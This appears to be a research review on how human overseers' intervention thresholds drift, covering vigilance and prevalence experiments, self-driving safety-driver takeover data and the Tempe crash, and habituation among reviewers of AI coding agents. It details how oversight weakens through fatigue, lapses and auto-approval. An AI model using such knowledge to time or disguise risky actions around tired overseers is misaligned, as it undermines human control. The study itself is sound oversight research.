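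McCarley and Yamani found all three changes between the first and last blocks. The raised criterion and the lapses have held up well in later work with visual tasks, but the loss of sensitivity has not:

- Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, ran two online versions with 102 and 192 people. They found decisive evidence for a higher criterion and more lapses, and no strong evidence either way about sensitivity.
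- Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, reached a similar result in a replication that they had registered in advance.
- Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, fitted curves to existing data from 553 people on a different task and found no change in sensitivity. They suggest that McCarley and Yamani's participants, who had to keep the standard gap in mind, may simply have remembered it less accurately by the end.
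- *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports a test with 356 people under conditions chosen to encourage a loss of sensitivity, with moving visual noise and 40 trials a minute. The evidence against such a loss was decisive. A reanalysis of an earlier study's data also traced its apparent loss to a badly specified model.

The review *The vigilance decrement* describes an older experiment in which the wrong measure produced an apparent loss of sensitivity. Participants watched for words that named four-legged creatures, and some also saw occasional lures, which named other creatures. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers analyzed all responses. When they analyzed only targets and lures, where people did make false alarms, the criterion still shifted but sensitivity no longer fell.

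Reading and understanding an agent's proposed commands is very different from responding to dots on a screen. Gyles and colleagues used a somewhat closer task, in which participants saw a column of four three-digit readings every 1.5 seconds and judged which of two distributions the readings came from. Lapses again became more common over time, and people who lapsed became less likely to guess yes. But their estimates of the average also became more precise, and the net effect on their answers was modest. Fatigue may therefore distort a code reviewer's labels less than the dot experiments suggest, at least over a short session.

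### When the thing people look for becomes rare

How people watch for dangers can also change because the dangers become less frequent. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues studied this in seven experiments with Harvard students (*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, 2018). In the first, 21 participants judged 1,000 dots, one at a time, as blue or not blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other, that share was 50% for the first 200 trials, then fell in steps to 6% by trial 351 and stayed there. By the end, the second group called dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgments hardly changed.

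The effect was hard to remove. It appeared among 39 participants even though the researchers told those in the decreasing group that blue dots would become less common. It also appeared when the drop was sudden. In another experiment, with 91 people, the researchers told some participants to answer consistently and also offered some of those a $10 bonus for the five most consistent people. In the statistical model, the coefficient for the shift was 22 without any instruction, 28 with the instruction alone and 15 with both. The bonus may have reduced the shift a little, but the instruction alone did not. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the borderline dots blue.

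Two further experiments are closer to an overseer's work. In one, 48 participants judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rare, participants judged more of the neutral ones to be threatening. In the other, 84 participants played members of an ethics board who approved or rejected short research proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would actually cause itching. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. If people who supervise robots behave the same way, they will become stricter as the robots become safer.

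Research on visual search suggests the reverse. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that people looking for targets among other objects missed 7% of them when half the displays contained a target, but 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* restates these figures and lists replications with letters, baggage scans, driving hazards and medical images. In a later experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched simulated X-rays of luggage for guns and knives. Misses again rose considerably when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, mainly because people became more reluctant to call an ambiguous object a weapon. Professional training does not remove the problem, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport screeners. The paper also notes that researchers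 have found the effect hard to eliminate.

### Why the two effects point in opposite directions

*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) brought together researchers from both sides. They noticed that Levari's participants never learned whether their answers were right. In their first experiment, they analysed data from 51 people who judged blue and purple dots twice, once with feedback after every answer and once without. Each time, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. Without feedback, people became more willing to say blue, as in Levari's experiments. With feedback, they became less willing, as in the search experiments. Sensitivity stayed largely the same, so the change was mainly in the criterion.

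Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to what people can monitor. Without feedback, people know only their own answers. They notice that they are saying "blue" less often, suspect that they have become too reluctant to say it, and compensate. With feedback, they can also see their errors. When most dots are purple, most errors are false alarms, so people try to reduce them by saying "blue" less often.

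A second experiment, with 48 people and shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave the same result with feedback. People who started without feedback became more willing to report the rare shape, whereas those who had just finished the round with feedback kept their cautious criterion when the feedback stopped. An overseer's threshold may therefore depend partly on the last job they did. Lyu and colleagues also cite a study of fingerprint examiners, who became more reluctant to report rare matches when they had feedback but showed no shift without it.

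*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, by Albrecht and Spektor, discusses a competing account of why concepts widen. Range-frequency theory holds that people judge an item partly by its place between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among recent items. A dot exactly in the middle of the color range is bluer than 50% of the dots when half of them come from the blue half of the range, but bluer than 94% when only 6% do. Similarly, a slight wobble from a much improved robot might be the worst thing its supervisor has seen all week. In support of this account, Levari found in 2022 that the effect shrank or disappeared when he extended the range of the rare category so that borderline items kept their relative position. Albrecht and Spektor doubt that rank explains everything, though, because other researchers found the widening in judgments of women's body size but not men's.

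Feedback cannot fully explain missed targets either. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, found that people missed more of the rare targets even without feedback. Their 60 participants looked for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had just been thinking about the search or about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference between the groups. A T is unmistakable once someone has found it, so there was little room for the widening that Levari saw with borderline colours. Participants reported their own mind wandering, and the experimenters could not assign it at random, but the result suggests that many misses in search tasks come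 from lapses of attention rather than a higher criterion.

An overseer of a learning agent sees the collisions they fail to prevent but usually cannot tell which of their stops were false alarms. By Lyu and colleagues' reasoning, people become more reluctant to act because they see their own false alarms, so an overseer who never sees them could well drift towards stopping the agent more often. Long quiet shifts would also encourage lapses in attention. The same overseer might then stop the agent for harmless wobbles while alert, but miss a real danger when their attention lapses. This is a guess, since Lyu and colleagues tested only complete feedback and no feedback, not the partial feedback described here.

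### An overseer of an agent that improves

Some change in an overseer's behaviour is correct when danger becomes rarer. Suppose the overseer steps in at a judged risk of p* = 0.1, the threshold that follows from treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. Bayes' rule gives the odds of danger after looking at a scene:

odds after looking = odds before looking × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often such a scene occurs in dangerous situations than in safe ones. A risk of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. If one act in ten is dangerous, the odds are already 1 to 9 before the overseer looks, so a likelihood ratio of 1 is enough to justify stepping in. If the agent improves until only one act in a hundred is dangerous, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and the required ratio is

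(1/9) / (1/99) = 99/9 = 11

The overseer now needs evidence that is eleven times as strong, even though a collision is as harmful as before. With a sensitivity of d′ = 2, the criterion moves from 1 to 2.2. The table compares this rational overseer with one who keeps the old criterion and one whose idea of danger has widened, represented by an arbitrary lower criterion of 0.5. In each case, 1% of acts are dangerous.

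| Overseer | Criterion | Actual risk at the criterion | Dangerous acts stopped | Safe acts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts to the new rate | 2.2 | 10% | 42% | 1.4% |
| Keeps the old criterion | 1 | 1% | 84% | 16% |
| Widens the idea of danger | 0.5 | 0.4% | 93% | 31% |

Only the first overseer has kept the same risk threshold, but this person looks in the log as if they have become careless, because the share of dangerous acts they stop has halved from 84% to 42%. Dangerous acts have become much rarer, so the number that get past this overseer has still fallen, from about 159 to 58 in every 10,000 acts. The second overseer looks steady in the log but now stops acts that carry a risk of only 1%.

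The criterion shifts in the vigilance experiments may partly have the same explanation. Gyles and colleagues think people probably raise their criterion as they get used to how rare the signals are. If so, some of what looks like fatigue is learning, and a rest break would not reverse it.

A learner that pools old and new interventions can get opposite labels for what looks like the same situation, even if its overseer is perfectly rational. For example, when one act in ten is dangerous, a scene with evidence of x = 1.5 carries a risk of 23%, and the overseer stops the agent. When the rate falls to one in a hundred, the same scene carries a risk of 2.7%, and the overseer lets the agent continue. Each label is right for the version of the agent that the overseer was watching, so the developer needs to record the version as well as the date.

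The adjustment becomes dangerous if the agent gets worse again, for instance after a faulty update. If one act in ten is dangerous again and the overseer has not noticed, an overseer using the criterion of 2.2 misses about 579 dangerous acts per 10,000 acts, compared with 159 under the original criterion. All of these figures assume that improvement changes only how often danger occurs. If the agent first learned to avoid the obvious dangers, the remaining ones would be subtler and harder for the overseer to tell from safe acts.

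### A simulated reviewer with limited capacity

So far, the rate of danger has come from the agent. The number of decisions an overseer faces also depends on how often the system asks for one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a person who reviews the actions of a coding agent, such as installing a package or deleting files. An automated guard gives each action a risk score. Actions below a cut-off run at once, and the rest go to the reviewer. Turan assumes that the reviewer's reliability r depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far:

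r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. Each of the next 40 reviews lowers reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. This is close to the lapse term in the vigilance model for a reviewer who always approves when inattentive. It has no criterion, so it does not describe threshold drift.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge, and varied the guard's cut-off.

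| Capacity C | Best share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard that sends the reviewer too few actions lets dangerous ones through itself, while one that sends too many wears the reviewer out before some of the dangerous actions arrive. The best share to send is therefore below 100%, but this follows almost directly from the assumed formula, as Turan acknowledges. The figures of 64% to 72% also depend on the test set, in which 83 of the 125 actions, or about two-thirds, needed approval or should have been blocked. The best share could be very different for a coding agent whose actions are mostly harmless. The simulated reviewer also never recovers with rest and never rejects a safe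 action by mistake.

Turan also measured disagreement about which actions are risky, using three language-model personas: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Turan designed the personas to differ in caution, much as the strict and lenient overseers in the warehouse do, so a developer cannot use the kappa to estimate how much real reviewers would disagree. Turan tested no human reviewers for either result, and the only human judgments in the data are the reference labels, which Turan assigned alone.

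## Safety drivers in self-driving car tests

Turan models a tired reviewer with a formula, but companies that test self-driving cars pay people to do a similar job. While the software drives, a safety driver, or test driver, sits behind the wheel, watches the road, and takes control if something looks wrong. The switch back to manual driving is called a disengagement. California has required companies to report disengagements on its public roads since 2014.

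Safety drivers now oversee only part of the testing. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts 36 companies with permits to test with a driver, down from a high of 58. Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them with no driver in the car.

*Order to Adopt*, the 2026 rules of the California Department of Motor Vehicles, requires test drivers to have held a valid licence for three years, with a nearly clean driving record and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years. Their employer must teach them what the system can and cannot do and how to recover from hazardous situations. Legal limits on working hours cover only those who test heavy vehicles. The requirements for test drivers do not set a level of risk at which they should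 take over, so each company, and in practice each driver, has to choose one.

A disengagement happens either when the car detects a fault and alerts the driver to take over, or when the driver takes over unprompted. Only unprompted takeovers reflect an intervention threshold, because a driver who responds to an alert is not deciding whether the situation is risky enough to require intervention.

Takeovers also help developers improve the software. Waymo told the DMV in its report for 2016 that disengagements were a natural part of testing and helped its engineers extend what the software could do. Waymo (2017) also called them a natural part of testing in a blog post. In this account, people study a takeover and then decide what to change, whereas methods such as HG-DAgger train a network directly on the driver's corrections. An engineer can dismiss a takeover as overcautious, which a network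 that copies corrections cannot do. Waymo's statements are about a decade old and do not establish how any developer uses takeovers today.

### Reaction times and trust

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, studied the first California reports, covering September 2014 to November 2015. Seven companies filed reports, and Tesla's listed no disengagements. The cars drove 460,097 miles in autonomous mode, and Google's cars accounted for 92% of that distance. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact reaction times, so the reaction-time analysis uses only their data.

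The DMV defined reaction time as the time from the car's alert about a technology failure to when the driver took control. The average was 0.83 seconds over 165 system failures in Google's cars and 0.84 seconds over 487 in Mercedes-Benz's. Individual times varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.53 and 0.90 seconds.

Drivers' reaction times rose slightly as each company accumulated miles. The correlation was 0.161 for Google and 0.122 for Mercedes-Benz. Both were statistically significant, but accumulated miles account for only about 2.6% and 1.5% of the variation in reaction times (the squared correlations). Dixit and colleagues attribute the rise to drivers' growing trust in the cars.

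These data do not measure trust, however. They also do not identify the drivers, and the mileage is the company's total, not each driver's. The same drivers may have become slower to react, or the companies may have hired slower ones. Later failures may also have been less urgent. Even if trust did slow the drivers, this would not be threshold drift, because the car had already alerted them to the failure. A driver can become slower to answer alerts and still take over unprompted at the same level of risk as before.

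Dixit and colleagues also found that drivers took over more often in months when the cars disengaged themselves more often per mile, with a correlation of 0.73. They again explain this by trust, arguing that drivers who have seen the system fail are quicker to step in. This is plausible, and such drivers would be the opposite of the trusting overseer in the first section, who expected too little danger and stepped in too late.

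But software that often detects its own faults probably also makes more mistakes it doesn't detect, so even a driver with a fixed threshold would take over more often. The two companies also had very different disengagement rates, roughly 1 per 1,000 miles for Google and 980 for Mercedes-Benz. If the calculation pooled their monthly data, that gap could produce most of the correlation. A better test would show the same drivers the same situations before and after a run of failures.

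### Replaying takeovers in simulation

When a safety driver takes over, there is normally no way to see what would have happened otherwise. Google partly solved this problem by simulating the rest of the scene with the software still in control. Dixit and colleagues describe the procedure and its results, which Google included in its 2015 report to the DMV.

The companies had told their drivers to take over as often as they felt necessary, whether for safety, for comfort or because another road user was behaving erratically. This instruction encourages a low threshold, which makes sense on public roads, where an unnecessary takeover does little harm. Google reported a driver's takeover only if safe operation had required it, which left 69 cases. Its engineers then simulated how the car would have interacted with the people and vehicles around it, and in 13 of the 69 cases the simulation ended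 in a collision. Google still classed the other 56 as safety-critical because they involved problems such as misreading traffic lights, failing to yield to pedestrians or cyclists, and breaking traffic laws.

These figures give a rough upper bound on the drivers' threshold. Suppose the drivers judged the risk of a collision correctly and took over whenever it reached p*. Every takeover then carried a risk of at least p*, so the average risk over all takeovers was also at least p*. In the replays, that average was 13/69, or 19%, so p* was at most 19%. By the formula in the first section, the drivers therefore treated a missed collision as at least 56/13, or about 4.3, times as bad as an unnecessary takeover.

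This bound is rough. With 69 cases, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 30%. The drivers were trying to prevent traffic violations as well as collisions. The takeovers that Google left out would probably have lowered the average. The estimate also pools all the drivers, so it could combine very cautious people with very relaxed ones.

By the same formula, a takeover can be correct even if its replay ends safely, because a single replay shows only one possible outcome. To estimate the risk the driver faced, an engineer could run the scene many times with small changes, for example to a cyclist's speed.

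The share of necessary takeovers is also a poor way to compare drivers, because it can differ between two drivers who both take over at a risk of 10% if one drives on quiet suburban streets and the other in a city centre.

| Driver | Takeovers at 10% risk | Takeovers at 50% risk | Expected collisions in replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb | 90 | 10 | 14 out of 100 |
| City centre | 50 | 50 | 30 out of 100 |

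The suburban driver looks twice as cautious only because the city produces more serious situations. A developer could instead compare the least risky situations in which each driver took over, or give both drivers the same prepared scenes, as in the calibration tasks discussed later.

Replay also requires a definition of a safe ending. If any ending without a collision counts as safe, 56 of the 69 takeovers (81%) were false alarms. By Google's account, none were false alarms if the car must also obey traffic law and yield to pedestrians. A model trained on labels based only on collisions could learn that running a red light at an empty junction is acceptable.

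The simulator must also predict how other people would have behaved if the car had kept going. A pedestrian in the recording, for example, may have stepped back because the driver braked. The developer usually makes these assumptions and also benefits if its car looks safe. The DMV now requires companies to report takeovers made in response to system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations". A company may still use replay to label its training data, but it must report such a takeover even if the replay shows no harm.

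Replaying takeovers also misses the times when a driver should have taken over but didn't, which are usually discovered only when something goes wrong.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data, its camera footage and the safety driver's phone records, and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

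The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 mph when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road away from any crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency if braking could only make a crash less severe, not prevent it, and relied on the operator to act instead. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking.

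The operator had placed her phone near the bottom of the centre console at the start of the trip and was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and back up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

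The investigators concluded that fatigue, drugs and inexperience played no part. They attributed the safety driver's distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. She looked away for long periods throughout the trip, which does not resemble the gradual decline in the vigilance experiments. Her attention may have declined over weeks of uneventful driving, but data from a single trip cannot show this.

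In the earlier model, the operator's failure to intervene was a lapse of attention rather than a high threshold, but the two look the same in a log of takeovers. If the pedestrian had crossed a few seconds later and reached the other side unharmed, the log would have shown no takeover, just as if the operator had been watching and seen no reason to intervene.

Uber had installed a camera facing the operator, so it could have checked whether an operator who did not intervene was watching the road. The NTSB found that the company could review its operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did so. Developers could also use such recordings to improve training data, by counting a lack of intervention as approval only when the driver was looking at the road and discarding the other cases.

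Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019), while other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two. The NTSB found that removing the second operator increased the demands on the remaining one and took away a safeguard, even though Uber had installed a new interface that simplified the monitoring. If each of two operators were inattentive 20% of the time, independently of the other, both would be inattentive only 4% of the time. Real pairs would probably do worse, since they can distract each other or each assume that the other is watching.

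Takeover data also depend on how many operators are in the car. If either of two operators can prompt a takeover, the stricter person's threshold applies while both are attentive. When one of them leaves, takeovers may become rarer even though the car has not improved and neither person's threshold has changed. A developer who pools logs from before and after such a change would need to record how many operators were in the car.

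After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. It also changed the software and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the pedestrian and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Replay can therefore test new software on takeovers and also on dangers that the operator missed, if someone has since identified them. Like Google's replay results, this one came from the company whose car was being tested.

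### Why takeover counts are not comparable

Until 2026, companies reported disengagements under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations. The rule covered cases in which the technology failed or "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the driver to take immediate control. In the second category, the driver decided to take over, and the company later decided whether safety had required it.

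Companies could interpret this rule in different ways. Google left out takeovers that were not needed for safety. But the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. A company that followed this broader reading would have reported more disengagements than Google, even with identical cars and drivers.

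Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, published these counts from the first reports. The last column is the miles divided by the disengagements.

| Company | Miles in autonomous mode | Reported disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | 935 | 625 | 1.5 |
| Nissan | 1,485 | 106 | 14 |
| Delphi | 16,662 | 405 | 41 |
| Google | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |

Google's cars drove about 830 times as far per disengagement as Bosch's. Different thresholds among drivers could hardly explain a gap of that size, since the strict overseer in the first section stopped only about twice as many approaches as the lenient one. Most of the gap must come from the software, the roads, the purpose of the tests and the way each company applied the rule. But a twofold difference in how often drivers intervene is enough to reverse the ranking of two companies whose cars are about equally good.

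The totals also combine disengagements initiated by the driver with those initiated by the car. Drivers initiated only 69 of Google's 341, and the car initiated the other 272. A later study of 159,840 California disengagements by Boggs and colleagues stressed the need to separate the two kinds, according to the literature review in *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*. Dixit and colleagues add that companies test to gather data, so they don't aim to minimize disengagements. A company that seeks out difficult junctions will have more takeovers than one that repeats an easy route, and may learn more from them.

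People still use the counts to judge companies. Consumer Watchdog cited the rise in disengagements reported by the robotaxi developer Nuro, from 103 in 2024 to 244 in 2025, as a bad sign for a planned robotaxi service. Comparing one company's counts across years is fairer than comparing them with a rival's, but the rise means little without the miles driven in both years. The comparison also requires that Nuro's drivers, their instructions and their routes stayed much the same. The DMV cautioned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

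### The 2026 reporting rules

On 28 April 2026, the DMV adopted rules that abolish disengagement reports. Companies that test with a driver must instead file monthly reports covering each takeover made in response to a system failure, defined as a malfunction that keeps the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. This requirement begins 120 days after the rules take effect, or in late August 2026 if they took effect on the day of adoption.

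The DMV's reasons closely match the problem of inconsistent thresholds. Companies had argued that drivers often disengage the system for discretionary or routine reasons that do not indicate a failure of the car. The DMV agreed and concluded that the old reports had not provided meaningful insight into safety.

The new counts should therefore measure the cars more accurately but show less about the safety drivers, because the state's data no longer include cases where a nervous driver takes over from a car that is working properly. The company still has to judge which takeovers were responses to a failure, and it has a reason to define failure narrowly, because a company that applies to test without a driver must submit its failures from the previous year.

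Companies must also report when a car brakes hard while driving itself. The DMV's threshold, which applies on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, is a speed reduction of at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. No driver has to judge whether the situation was dangerous, so these counts avoid the problem of differing human thresholds. They still depend on the roads where each company tests, and they include both necessary braking, such as for a child, and unnecessary braking, such as for a plastic bag.

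Neither the old reports nor the new ones identify the driver who took over. Under the old rule, companies reported only whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated the disengagement. Under the new one, they report the time, place and cause. Companies must give the DMV the name and licence number of every test driver, but the rules do not require them to link those names to takeovers. Finding out whether one driver is stricter than another, or has become more lenient over the years, would require the company's own logs.

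## Reviewers and users of AI coding agents

Open-source software projects keep better records of individual overseers than California, whose public records do not show which safety driver took over. When an AI coding agent such as GitHub Copilot, Devin or OpenAI Codex finishes a change to a project's code, it submits the change as a pull request, and a person reviews it before the project accepts ("merges") it. The hosting site GitHub records who reviewed each pull request, when, and with what verdict. These reviewers are overseers who judge the agent's work after it is finished but before the change takes effect.

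### Rising approval among repeat reviewers

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed individual reviewers in AIDev, a collection of pull requests that five coding agents submitted to fairly popular projects between January and July 2025. They included the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these requests, 11,429 reviews in all, and compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half.

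When the researchers divided each reviewer's history into tenths, approvals rose gradually from 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The remaining reviews, 61% at the start and 52% at the end, contained only comments. A request for changes is the closest thing here to an intervention, so by that measure the intervention rate per review halved. But much of the rise in approvals came from reviewers who would earlier have commented without giving a verdict.

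Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% did not change. These shares are weak evidence about any particular reviewer, because the median reviewer had 17 reviews. Each half of those reviews contained only eight or nine, so a single verdict could move the approval rate by more than ten percentage points.

Reviewers also left fewer inline comments, which are attached to particular lines of code. These fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. Reviewers whose approval rate rose more tended to have a larger drop in comments (a correlation of −0.56). The median time from opening a request to its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think requests waited longer in a queue and then got a quicker look, and they favour habituation under a growing workload as the explanation.

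The comments are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because their number depends on how many problems there are to find as well as how carefully the reviewer looks. Someone who reads every line of a flawless change may have no comments. An agent that made fewer mistakes would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and both trends would be strongest among the reviewers who saw the most improvement.

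In a follow-up on the same data, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) examined the wording of 10,104 inline comments and found no decline in varied vocabulary, technical detail or calls for action. The average comment was about 17.5 words long in both the first and the last tenth. The comments people still wrote had therefore not become noticeably shallower, but these measures don't cover problems they no longer noticed. Each reviewer's later comments differed in content from the earlier ones by more than chance, but that could be because a project had moved on to different work.

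### What the controls rule out

One check in *Habituation at the Gate* separates the effect of experience from that of the calendar date by using both the number of reviews so far and the date to predict each reviewer's approvals. Experience had a positive effect for 65% of the 343 reviewers whose data allowed a fit, while the average effect of the date was close to zero. This counts against a cause that affected everyone at once, such as the release of a better model.

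But a reviewer's experience always increases over time, so the method can separate the effect of experience from that of the date only through changes in how often the person reviews, and 17 reviews provide little data for this. The agent's code changes can also actually improve as the reviewer gains experience, whatever the date, because a reviewer who assigns the agent its tasks may learn which ones it handles well and describe them more clearly.

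The size of the changes did not explain the rise in approvals either, since the median number of changed lines stayed flat. Later requests could still have been easier or better written.

To compare agents' code with human-written code, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. Approval of agents' work rose to 41.7% by July, while approval of human work fell to 29.1% by June, the last month with plenty of data. This rules out reviewers becoming more lenient about everything, but improvements in the agents would produce the same divergence. The study compared the two pools of reviews month by month instead of tracking individual reviewers, because only 26 reviewers had enough reviews of agents' work both early and late in the period.

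Finally, the researchers looked at people who had reviewed more than one agent. Their approval rates rose by 9 to 10 points each for Codex, Copilot and Devin, which suggests that the reviewers had changed, not just one company's product. However, the samples are small, and the companies updated all these agents during 2025. The approval rate for a fourth agent, Cursor, fell by 10 points, based on only ten pairs of reviewer and agent.

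None of these checks measures whether the code was any good, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

### A better agent or a laxer reviewer

A hypothetical reviewer sees 1,000 changes, 200 of them faulty, and rejects 80% of the faulty ones and 5% of the good ones. Some months later, the reviewer's overall rejection rate has fallen from 20% to 12.5%. The table gives three ways this could have happened, with the reviewer's sensitivity about the same in each (d′ ≈ 2.5).

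| Situation | Faulty changes submitted | Faulty changes rejected | Good changes rejected | Rejection rate | Faulty share of accepted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 160 | 40 | 20% | 5.0% |
| Better agent | 100 | 80 | 45 | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| Laxer reviewer | 200 | 116 | 9 | 12.5% | 9.6% |
| Both | 150 | 105 | 20 | 12.5% | 5.1% |

The review log records only the rejection rate, which is identical in the last three rows, but the accepted code differs. The project accepts half as many faulty changes as before if the agent has improved, and about twice as many if the reviewer has become laxer. If both have happened, the faulty share of accepted code hardly changes, and part of the reviewer's added leniency is justified because faults have become rarer.

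The most obvious way to separate these cases is to track what happens to the code after the merge. Projects sometimes undo ("revert") a change that turns out badly. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) tracked reverts for 90 days in data that also came largely from AIDev. Projects reverted 6.1% of merged changes from Codex, 12.5% from Copilot and 14.5% from Devin, compared with 11.5% from people. The study did not break these rates down by the reviewer's experience, but it shows that such a breakdown is possible.

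A reviewer who moved from Devin's pull requests to Codex's would see the revert rate more than halve without becoming any stricter, so any comparison of revert rates would have to stay within one agent, and ideally within one version and one kind of task. Reverts are also an imperfect measure of quality. Kraishan identified them from the messages attached to later edits of the most-changed file, which misses faults that somebody rewrote without saying so. A project can also revert only the faults that somebody notices, so if a whole team becomes less attentive, both rejections and reverts may fall.

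Outcomes after the merge also leave out rejected changes. Independent reviewers could fill that gap by judging a random sample of accepted and rejected changes from both periods, without knowing the dates or the original verdicts. Their estimates of the faulty share among accepted and among rejected changes would be enough to calculate every number in the table.

### A planted dangerous command

A more direct approach is to hold the quality of the agent's action constant. Anthropic did this with Claude Code, its coding agent, which can ask the user's permission before it runs a command or edits a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17%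 among those who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

This decline looks more like the lapses of attention in the vigilance experiments than the effect of a higher threshold, since people with a high threshold should still stop unmistakable dangers. Its direction also matches Turan's simulated reviewer, who tires as requests pile up. A better agent cannot explain the decline, because the planted commands were dangerous whatever the agent's general quality.

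Each tester saw only one planted command, however, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Testers who had reached 50 requests when the command appeared may have been fast clickers from the start. The study would have needed several planted commands per person to show individual change. The testers also worked in an environment supplied by the study, where a mistake could not harm their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic used the study to argue for its own product, an automated check called auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

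### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Ordinary users of Claude Code can oversee it in more than one way, which makes their behaviour harder to summarise in a single threshold. They can approve actions one at a time, or switch on full auto-approval and interrupt the agent if they dislike what it is doing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, reports how both habits vary with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved everything in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the moment the agent stops.)

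Experienced users approve more but also interrupt more, whereas a single threshold that rose with experience would make them interrupt less. Anthropic attributes this pattern to a change in how users oversee the agent. A user who checks every action beforehand can refuse a bad one at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt. With auto-approval on, the user can object only by interrupting.

The overall interruption rate could have risen from 5% to 9% without any change in users' standards. Suppose that users interrupt 1% of turns in sessions with manual approval and 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions, at every level of experience, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. With 20% of sessions auto-approved, the overall interruption rate is 0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%. With 40%, it is 0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%. The 1% and 21% rates are invented to fit the published totals,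 and the real ones may be quite different. An analyst would have to compare interruption rates within each mode to find out whether users had become stricter or more lenient.

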